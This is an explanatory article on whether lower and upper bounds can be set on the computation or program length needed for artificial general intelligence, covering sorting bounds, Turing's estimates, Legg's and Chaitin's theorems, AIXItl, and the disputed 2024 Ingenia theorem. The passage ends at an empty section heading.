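# Bounding the complexity of different routes to artificial general intelligence

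## What does it mean to bound the complexity of a route to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A route to AGI is a method of building such a machine. Well-known proposals include copying a human brain into a computer, re-running evolution in software, and training an agent with rewards. Bounding the complexity of a route means showing that it needs at least, or at most, a certain amount of some resource, usually computation or program length.

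Such bounds could help forecasters judge how soon AGI might arrive. An engineer who knows how much concrete a dam needs, and how fast the nearby plants can make it, can say that the dam will take at least five years, even if every drawing is complete. An open problem in mathematics has no comparable minimum, because a proof takes almost no material to write down and one good idea may solve the problem next week. AGI could resemble either case. Forecasters can rule out an early arrival if every route needs far more computation than the world's computers can supply, but not if the missing ingredient is mostly an idea. A minimum for each route would also help AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, estimate how long they have to prepare.

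### The routes

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. How much detail that takes is an open question. The model could be as simple as a graph of which neurons connect to which, with a rule for updating each neuron, or so detailed that it tracks every atom in the body. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion among researchers about one uploading plan, includes a standard argument that most of the brain's material can be left out. People think and react quickly, so slow processes such as chemical changes to DNA probably play no part from moment to moment. Researchers can also roughly check how much detail is needed by comparing how much alcohol alters a single neuron in a dish with how much it alters a drinker. If slight changes to neurons make a large difference to the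 person, the model has to copy neurons closely.

Simulated evolution starts with a population of simple programs, copies them with random changes, keeps the copies that do best, and repeats. Natural evolution produced human intelligence, so a process of this general kind can succeed. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, cautions that this success may reveal little about the effort required.

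In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that earned reward more likely. The resources this takes depend heavily on how much experience the agent needs before it becomes competent and how often it receives a useful reward.

### Running cost, search cost and description length

"Complexity" can refer to three easily confused quantities. Running compute is the computation needed to operate an intelligent program once it exists. Search compute is the computation needed to find or train the program. Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object or behaviour.

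A solution can be short and quick to run but still take a long time to find. The code for a six-digit lock is about 20 bits long, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, and entering it takes six key presses. A thief who doesn't know the code may have to try a million codes. In chess, the difficulty is in running the solution. A programmer could write a few pages of code that play perfectly by following every legal line to the end of the game, but no computer would ever finish choosing the first move.

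The routes to AGI also require resources at different stages. Uploading avoids most of the search, because evolution and a human life have already done it, but scanning the brain and running the copy take substantial resources. Evolution and reinforcement learning need a lot of computation for the search, though the resulting program might need little to run. Comparing a figure for uploading with one for evolution is therefore meaningless unless we know which quantity each one measures.

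Units cause a similar confusion. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. The size of a computation is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a computer in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s (10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. Researchers usually give the computation needed to run a mind as a speed, since a mind has to keep up with the world around it, and the computation needed to search for one as a total. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^15 is five orders of magnitude larger than 10^10. Guesses about AGI often differ by five orders of magnitude or more.

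### Floors, ceilings and estimates

A lower bound, or floor, is an amount of a resource below which nobody can complete the task. The firmest kind is a proved floor, which follows from a theorem and so holds no matter how clever the method is.

Many theorems in computer science give a weaker, conditional floor, which holds only if an unproved assumption is true. The most famous such assumption is that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. If the two classes differ, no method that fast can decide, for every list of cities, whether a salesman can visit them all within a given total distance. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If someone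 proved them equal, the conditional theorem would still be true, but the floor would no longer hold.

An upper bound is an amount known or argued to be enough, and the simplest way to get one is from a system that already works. Human brains produce human-level thought, so whatever a brain does is enough for it, which is hard to dispute. Expressing that bound in FLOP/s is harder, because a researcher has to decide which events in the brain count as operations and how many of them occur. The resulting bound is only as reliable as those decisions.

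The remaining kind of claim is an estimate, a best guess from the evidence that could be too high or too low. Most published "bounds" on AGI are estimates or ceilings inferred from brains and evolution. Proved floors are much rarer.

If C(r) is the least computation with which route r can produce AGI, then the least computation for AGI by any means is the minimum of C(r) over all routes. One working route that uses a known amount of computation gives an upper bound on that minimum, even if nothing is known about the other routes. A lower bound on the minimum requires a lower bound on C(r) for every route. For example, if someone proved lower bounds of 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP for three routes (invented figures), reaching AGI by any of those three would take at least 10^25 FLOP, but a fourth route might need only 10^20.

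A longer list of routes does not settle the question either. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists five ways to reach an intellect far above the human level: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improvements to biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The "artificial intelligence" entry alone includes every program anyone might ever write.

### How a method can escape a floor

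For some narrow tasks, computer scientists have found limits that hold for every possible method. The standard example is sorting, or putting a list of items in order. The Washington University lecture *How Fast Can We Sort?*, which draws on slides by Ron Cytron, Jeremy Buhler and Steve Cole, starts with the upper bound. This is the easier one to find, because any working method provides it. Merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons to sort 1,000 items, so the best method needs no more than that either. A lower bound is harder because it has to hold even for what the lecture calls "algorithms we have never imagined".

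The proof gets there by ignoring how a method works and counting the answers it must be able to tell apart. Three different items can stand in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. In general n items can stand in n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Suppose that a method learns about the items only by asking whether one is larger than another. Each question has two possible answers, so a method that asks h questions can end in at most 2^h different ways. It has to be able to end in n! different ways, one for each order the items might have started in. So

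2^h ≥ n!, and therefore h ≥ log2(n!).

For three items, log2(6) is about 2.58, and the number of comparisons must be whole, so the worst case takes at least 3. For 1,000 items, log2(1000!) is about 8,529.4, so the worst case takes at least 8,530. Anderson (2021), in *Beyond Comparison Sorting*, explains the same argument as a process of elimination, in which each comparison can at best rule out half of the orders still possible.

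Merge sort's ceiling is only about 5% above this floor, but a proved floor can be much less informative. For example, every item must take part in at least one comparison, and each comparison involves two items, so sorting 1,000 items takes at least 500 comparisons. This proof is simpler, but its floor is only about a seventeenth of the first one, so it is not much use.

The course notes *Theoretical Limits of Sorting, O(n) Sorts* describe the result as one about "all possible algorithms of a given type", so it does not cover algorithms of other types. For example, a teacher with 1,000 exam papers, each marked from 0 to 100, can keep 101 tallies, go through the pile once adding to the right tally each time, and then write out the marks in order. This method, called counting sort, takes roughly n + k steps, where k is the number of possible values, so about 1,100 steps here, and it never compares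 one paper with another. The floor of 8,530 comparisons is still a correct theorem, but it does not apply, as Anderson points out for the closely related bucket sort, because the method is not a comparison sort.

Counting sort is faster for the exam marks because the teacher knows beforehand that they are whole numbers in a small range. If the items were 1,000 ten-digit numbers instead, the teacher would need 10^10 tallies and would do far better with merge sort. The lower bound that holds for every sorting method is much weaker. Somebody has to look at all 1,000 items, since an item that nobody has looked at could belong anywhere.

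Similarly, a lower bound on one route to AGI may not be a lower bound on AGI itself. A theorem that blind mutation and selection need at least a certain number of generations would apply to every search that mutates blindly, but not to a programmer who studied why a program failed and repaired it.

### Turing's figures

Estimates of what a thinking machine would need are nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage at that time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised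 if the game took more than 10^9 binary digits, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought faster machines were probably unnecessary, since the parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

The remaining problem was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and worked out that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His arithmetic is correct, since 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

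Turing touched on all three quantities. The remark about speed concerns the compute needed to run the program. The storage figure implies a rough ceiling on description length, because a program that fits into 10^9 bits has a description no longer than that. The fifty years are an estimate of the effort needed to find the program, measured in human labour instead of FLOP. The other figures are estimates too. The argument doesn't rule out a program a hundred times shorter, and Turing gave no reason to think that sixty people writing by hand was the most efficient way to get one.

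Turing immediately proposed a method that would take less work. Instead of writing an adult mind, programmers could write a simple "child machine" and educate it with about as much teaching as a human child gets. They would have to try many child machines, and Turing compared this process to evolution. In his analogy, the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation that will fix it.

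Turing also made an argument about reward that comes close to giving a real lower bound. If a teacher can communicate with a pupil only by rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. At one signal a second, a pupil that had to acquire all 10^9 binary digits of Turing's storage figure through reward would need about 32 years without a pause. Turing therefore proposed giving the machine other channels, so that the teacher could issue orders in a language. Teaching the machine to obey the orders would still take rewards and punishments, but far fewer, and their number would no longer limit what the machine could learn.

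## Can a minimum program length for general intelligence be proved?

Turing's figure of 10^9 binary digits was a rough upper bound on the length of a program that could play the imitation game. A proved lower bound would be a number L, with a proof that no program shorter than L bits can be generally intelligent. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a lower bound of this kind for very powerful learning programs. The proof is sound and relies on no unproved assumption, but the bound comes entirely from tasks that no person or machine could carry out in practice.

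### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }.

Here U is a fixed universal computer, which can run any program, and |q| is the length of program q in bits. U(q) = x means that U prints x and stops when it runs q. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to two million bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

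The choice of U makes a limited difference. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python. A single Python program, an interpreter, can run any LISP program. Putting the interpreter in front of a LISP program gives a Python program with the same output, so the shortest Python program for a string is never longer than the shortest LISP program plus the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so the two shortest lengths differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

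That constant is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but not for a claim that AGI needs at least 1,000 bits, since an interpreter can easily be longer than that. Somebody could even design a universal computer with a built-in AGI program that starts whenever the input begins with a 1. AGI would then have a one-bit program on that computer, so a lower bound in bits means little unless we know which computer it refers to.

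A more serious difficulty is that no program can compute K. Suppose some program M could. Then a programmer could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses M to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If M and the extra instructions take 10,000 bits (an invented figure), and specifying the number one million takes about 40 more, the second program is about 10,040 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. If M were longer, a number larger than a million would give the same contradiction.

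Upper bounds on K(x) are still easy to find. A computer can run all programs in parallel and record the shortest one so far that has printed x. The length of that program eventually falls to K(x), but nobody can tell when it has, because some shorter programs will still be running and might print x later.

### Legg's floor

General intelligence is a behaviour that many different programs could have, so proving anything about those programs requires a precise task. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) chose the task of predicting the next bit of a sequence. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always outputs a guess for the next one. It learns to predict an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so any minimum length proved under these conditions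 also applies to real machines.

Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method, learns every sequence that a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out. Legg asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be short and still nearly as general.

Short predictors can learn some complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of zeros, however complicated the beginning. But for every predictor p there is a sequence for which it predicts every bit wrongly (Lemma 3.3 in the paper). Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. For example, if p first predicts 0 and afterwards always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is the simple alternating pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

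The defeating sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant, because a program for it needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for flipping p's guesses. Letting the predictor guess at random some of the time doesn't help. The construction then uses whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance.

The floor, Theorem 4.3, follows quickly. Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. The sequence ω that defeats p cannot be one of these, so

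n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, and therefore K(p) > n − c.

So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million must itself be about a million bits long or longer.

Legg also proved a nearly matching upper bound (Lemma 4.2). His predictor contains a number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits go on printing forever. To guess the next bit, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel and waits until h of them have printed enough bits. It then ignores the programs whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far, and uses the next bit from the first remaining program as its guess. With enough data, it settles on a program that predicts every later bit correctly. The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting, because some programs get stuck and never print another bit.

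Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log2(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits plus a constant, and the lower bound is 1,000 bits minus a constant. Ignoring the constants, this gap is narrower than the one for merge sort. But nobody has a general way to find h. If a short program could compute h from n, the predictor could calculate h instead of storing it and would need only about log2(n) bits, which would contradict Theorem 4.3.

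Legg extended the result to reinforcement learners, because an agent that seeks reward has to predict which actions will bring it. For example, suppose an environment gives one point each time the agent's action, 0 or 1, matches the next bit of a hidden sequence. An agent that eventually wins every point, for every sequence of complexity up to n, predicts all those sequences, so it too must be longer than about n bits.

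### Two limits on proof

High complexity is impossible to compute in general and almost never provable in a particular case. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Chaitin (1971), in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, showed that every consistent formal system of the relevant kind has a constant L such that the system cannot prove any particular string to be more complex than L, even though almost all strings are. The paper measured complexity by the number of internal states of a simple computer, but the same argument works for complexity measured in bits.

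The argument resembles the one about M. A program can search through all proofs in the system until it finds one that ends in "K(x) > n" for some string x, and then print x. The axioms and the search instructions take a fixed number of bits, and specifying n takes only about log2(n) more, so for large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it found such a proof, it would print x, so K(x) would be less than n, which contradicts what the system had proved.

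The constant L is fairly small. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), an introduction to the field, roughly estimates it at no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices of formal system and computer. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but standard mathematics cannot prove that it does. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the barrier "surprisingly low".

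Chaitin's later lecture, *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, gave an exact figure for a related limit, on proving the binary digits of the probability that a particular computer stops when its program consists of random bits. A formal system might prove the first 7,581 digits, but each further digit requires at least one more bit of axioms. Such figures depend on the choice of computer. According to the survey *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's main objection to Chaitin's interpretation of the theorem was that the constant depends strongly on this arbitrary choice.

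Suppose that engineers had a working AGI stored in a file of 10^12 bits. The file's length would be an upper bound on the minimum program length for AGI. By Chaitin's theorem, they could never prove that the file's complexity is above about 100,000 bits, even if it is. The theorem doesn't rule out Legg's lower bound, because that bound applies to every program with a certain ability rather than to one specific string.

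Together, the two results lead to Theorem 7.1 in Legg's paper. If someone proved that a particular program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, they would also have a proof, by Theorem 4.3, that K(p) is greater than n − c. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof when n is large. So for every formal system, there is a threshold for n above which nobody can prove within the system that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although such predictors exist.

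Legg put the threshold "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of system and computer, but gave no calculation. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, which is very little room for a set of axioms and a program that searches through proofs. The figures of 7,581 and 100,000 are for different limits, but they suggest the threshold could be well above 1,000 on an ordinary computer.

Legg inferred that mathematics cannot discover extremely powerful learning algorithms, so at some point their development has to become mainly experimental. The theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that no one can prove a program has the ability. An engineer could still write a program that has it, without being able to prove so.

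### Where the floor comes from

Lemma 6.2 of the same paper greatly reduces the floor's significance for AGI. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence some program can print fast enough, taking fewer than 2^n steps for the first n bits once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps. Among the programs whose output matches those n bits and continues for at least one more, it picks the first in a fixed order and predicts that program's next bit. The predictor's length stays the same however complex the sequence is.

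This predictor can fail to learn only sequences that, again and again, take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth bit. For the hundredth bit, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, or 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, and each further bit doubles the time. Legg notes that an even faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n), would work just as well. Therefore, only sequences that are infeasible to compute require a long predictor, and an AGI can do everything people do without learning any of them.

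This also limits the significance of Theorem 7.1. Lemma 6.2 proves that a particular program can learn a very wide range of sequences. Unprovable cases arise only when the predictor must also learn the infeasible ones.

The theorem's target is also far beyond human ability in another way, because people do not learn every simple sequence, even those that are quick to compute. A short program can generate bits that look random, as encryption software does, and a person who saw only the bits would keep guessing no better than chance. If people failed on some sequence of complexity 200 (an invented figure), Theorem 4.3 could not give a lower bound above about 200 bits for a machine that only had to match them.

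The predictor of Lemma 6.2 is too slow to be practical. After 100 bits, it would run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps, to make one guess. It is short because it does all its computation at the moment of prediction.

### Trading length for time

The same exchange is possible for agents that act. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of an agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. It considers every program q that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives each one that fits its experience so far a weight of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out that the equation defining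 AIXI fits on a single line, and that ideal rational behaviour may well have a simple description. But no computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

Levin search is a method of this kind that a computer can run. It applies to problems where checking an answer is quick, such as finding two numbers whose product is a given number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that the method runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computing time, and checks every answer they produce. If some program of l bits finds the solution in time T, including the check, Levin search finds a solution within time 2^l × T.

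For a 20-bit program that takes one second, the search takes at most 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. For a 1,000-bit program, it could take 2^1000 steps, or about 10^301, even if the program itself needed only one step. A search of 10^30 steps would cover programs of up to about 100 bits, roughly the length of twelve typed characters. These figures are upper limits, so a search guided by evidence might take far less time.

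Levin search can't be applied directly to general intelligence, because there is no quick way to check whether a program is an AGI. Hutter notes that reinforcement learning does not fit the required form. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter avoided this problem with AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. Its designer sets a maximum program length l, a maximum time t for each decision, and a maximum proof length.

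AIXItl first goes through all possible proofs up to the maximum length and keeps each program of at most l bits that is proved never to overestimate the reward it will earn. Then, for each decision, it runs the remaining programs for up to t steps each and takes the action of the program with the highest reward estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could be selected by estimating an enormous reward. Hutter proved that, judged by these proven estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the three limits.

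AIXItl is very short because it only has to specify the limits and a fixed procedure. If l is 1,000 bits, t is 10^15 steps and the maximum proof length is 10,000 bits, writing down these three numbers takes about 73 bits. Raising l to 10^13 bits, more than a terabyte, would add only about 33 more. But the running time is enormous. With l = 1,000, checking the proofs beforehand takes about 10^3018 steps, and each decision then takes on the order of 2^1000 × 10^15 steps, or about 10^316.

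This limits how high a lower bound on length alone can be. If an AGI program of any size can justify its choices by proofs of this kind, then AIXItl with suitable limits does at least as well, and its length is a fixed amount plus at most a few hundred bits for any realistic limits. So a claim that every AGI program needs, for example, a billion bits would be false. However, Hutter acknowledges that some programs might make good decisions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them, so the proof condition could exclude them.

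A lookup table has the opposite problem. Suppose a table stores a good reply to every possible input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. Finding a reply takes only about 1,000 steps, one for each bit of the input. But the table needs 2^1000 entries, or about 10^301, so the same number now applies to the program's length instead of its running time.

One of Hutter's theorems caps the running time that a longer program can save, but the cap can be astronomically large. For any formally specified problem, the 2002 paper gives a fixed procedure that takes at most five times as long as any program with a proof of correctness and a proved time limit that can be computed quickly, plus some added terms. One of these terms grows roughly as 2 to the power of the length of the shortest suitable proof. The theorem also requires an exact specification of the problem, and nobody has one for general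 intelligence.

### Limiting length and time together

A common way to combine the two quantities, also due to Levin, is to add a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Saving one bit therefore offsets a doubling of the running time. A program of 1,000 bits that takes 10^15 steps per decision scores about 1,050, and both extremes score worse. AIXItl, with limits just large enough to include that program, scores at least 1,123, even without counting its fixed instructions and the initial search through proofs. The lookup table scores about 10^301 or more.

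Legg observed that the method of defeating a predictor p also works when complexity includes running time. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so each bit of the sequence that defeats p takes about as long to generate as p takes to make a guess. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of at most n bits in at most t steps per bit must therefore either be longer than about n bits or take more than about t steps per guess. This is a proved lower bound on length and time together, and it does not depend on infeasible sequences. But people cannot learn all these sequences either, so it is still not a lower bound for human-level intelligence. Legg concluded that a useful theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and might also have to consider how fast the predictor learns.

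Learning speed matters because experience can replace much of the search. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) start from the same factor of 2^l for tasks where the solver can check its answers. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from past data equals the information that the data and the solution share. If past data supplied 900 of the 1,000 bits of a solution, the factor would fall from 10^301 to about 10^30. They warn that a system with unlimited computing power can solve such tasks by brute force without learning anything, and argue that a measure of intelligence should count success per unit of time or computation.

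A useful lower bound for AGI would thus have the form "no program shorter than L bits that takes fewer than T steps per decision can learn this range of human tasks from this much experience". In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) offers a similar hypothesis, without proof, that an agent must start with a certain minimum amount of information about the world to learn a given set of goals with reasonable resources. Raj assumes a figure of 400 million bits for an agent that learns as well as a person, based on the size of the human genome, but adds that the smallest such program could be a very different size. Raj leaves open whether P ≠ NP would imply the hypothesis.

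## Can complexity theory show that learning human-level AI is intractable?

Legg's theorems concern the length of an intelligent program. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it might provide a lower bound on the time needed to find such a program. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a feasible amount of time. Their theorem shows that a much more general learning problem is hard, provided that a widely believed assumption is true, but it leaves open whether learning from human behaviour is hard.

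### Hard problems and easy cases

A computer can solve any problem in P in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example in NP is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Checking one setting takes a single pass through the list, but n variables have 2^n possible settings, which is about 10^15 for 50 variables.

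A reduction from one problem to another is a fast procedure for solving the first using any method that solves the second. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for all of NP. Most specialists therefore treat NP-hardness as strong evidence that no fast method exists. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as 3-SAT, is called NP-complete.

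The evidence concerns the worst case. No known polynomial-time method solves every instance, but typical instances may be easy. For example, if every condition in the list offers only two alternatives, a computer can always find the answer in polynomial time. NP-hardness also describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so it does not give the number of steps for any particular size.

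### An argument by analogy

An informal argument from the AI safety community, older than the 2024 proof, is that AGI seems to resemble NP-complete problems. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve all of NP, and an AGI would in a sense solve every problem, because people could hand each problem to it. Methods that powerful tend to be mathematically impossible, so perhaps AGI is hard to find as well. Solomonoff induction offers a second hint. A version limited to programs that run for at most T steps is computable but takes about T × 2^T steps. A device that solved NP-complete problems instantly would reduce that to a manageable number, under some assumptions about accuracy.

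Brains presumably work without such a device, so running an AGI cannot require one. The conjecture is therefore about search compute, specifically that the time needed to find a program that scores well on a measure of intelligence grows exponentially with the program's length. Evolution did find such a program, but according to this argument it did so by luck. In an infinite universe, even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere, and only beings who exist because of it can observe it. If this is right, engineers cannot design AGI from scratch and will have to copy the part of the brain that evolution found by chance.

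Critics replied that an exponential amount of computation can still be feasible at the problem size that matters, and the argument's proponent conceded this. They also pointed out that nobody needs the best program of a given length. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard, but quick rules of thumb find tours good enough for practical use. However, for some NP-hard problems, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard.

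Another critic asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out chess programs and image recognition. The proponent answered that those programs are narrow and do not look for patterns of every kind, but it is far from clear that people do either. The conjecture also relied on Levin's measure, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. Even 2^100 years of computation adds only about 160 bits, less than a line of code, so a high score mostly reflects a long program and is weak evidence of a long search.

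### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Turning an analogy into a theorem requires an exact definition of the problem. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) gave one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, using an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw random examples of human behaviour, free of error and bias, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, and that this program can be fast. If the task is still hard, the difficulty must lie in finding the program.

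The formal version is called AI-by-Learning. Ingenia receives a size limit K and a way of sampling from a distribution D of situations and behaviours. The task is to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. A program that picked behaviours at random would score |B_s| / |B|. The margin ε(n) and the success rate δ(n) need only be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough.

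This is a very low standard. Suppose situations take 1,000 bits to describe, there are 256 possible behaviours, people might show 64 of them in any given situation, and d is 1. Choosing a behaviour at random scores 25%. Ingenia succeeds if the learning method produces a program that scores 25.1% in as few as one attempt out of 1,000.

### The Ingenia Theorem

The proof uses a second, rather artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string of n bits labeled 0 or 1. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold, and the solver has to determine which. Either some fast program of size at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program of size at most k, fast or slow, beats guessing by more than 1/2^(n^a), where a is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 1,000 and a is one half, the best such program in the second case is right at most 50.00000003% of the time.

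*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) implies that distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, even though they are very far apart. The paper settled a long-standing open question about how hard it is to learn efficient programs from examples.

Van Rooij and colleagues then reduce Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. A solver for Perfect-vs-Chance can feed its examples to M as if they were human data, with the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and K equal to k. M returns a program, which the solver tests on fresh examples. The solver repeats this many times and keeps the program with the best score. If that program clearly beats chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second does.

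If M succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and about 25 million fresh examples per program are enough to distinguish 50.1% from 50% reliably. The repetition remains feasible for larger n because these numbers grow only polynomially. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so if no fast method exists for Perfect-vs-Chance, none exists for AI-by-Learning. The paper calls this the Ingenia Theorem.

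The paper presents the theorem as "a reliable *lower*-bound" on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data, because real engineers work under worse conditions than Ingenia. It argues that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and will be at best a "decoy" that looks human only in undemanding tests. It also argues that building one mental capacity at a time would not help, since a fast way of making the parts and joining them would be a fast way of making the whole.

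The paper also infers that existing AI systems must fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to reconcile with language models, which predict the next word of human writing far better than chance.

### Human data and arbitrary data

The central weakness is in what D means. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the original paper introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof needs M to work on every distribution that a fast program can sample from. The reduction gives M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might fail on these examples, in which case the solver would get a wrong answer and there would be no contradiction.

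The theorem does hold if AI-by-Learning means learning from any such distribution. But then the name "AI-by-Learning" is misleading, because the problem is the general one of learning a function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned efficiently.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would be unchanged, because it uses no fact about D except that a fast program can sample from it. It would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet pictures is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do that in 2012. Someone could reply that the networks somehow succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds an undoubtedly easy one. The same argument would also imply that it is intractable to learn to tell pictures with an average brightness below 128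 (on a scale from 0 to 255) from brighter ones.

This also undermines the claim to a lower bound. A lower bound for a simplified task applies to the original only if none of the changes makes the task harder. Clean data, free choice of method and a low pass mark all make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every distribution instead of one may make it much harder. Since nobody has shown which effect is larger, Guerzhoy concludes that the result is "not a real bound". He compares the mistake to calling a particular list of conditions hard to satisfy because the general problem is NP-complete, without checking whether the list belongs to a type that is easy to solve.

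One possible defence is that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy attributes this defence to the paper and to van Rooij's comments on social media. The restriction excludes too little. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess. Many distributions that are easy to sample look nothing like human behaviour, including some whose labels come from a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable.

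In a 2026 article described in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij and Guest went on to warn psychologists that research based on AI models "will never be an adequate substitute" for understanding human thought.

### What a repair would need

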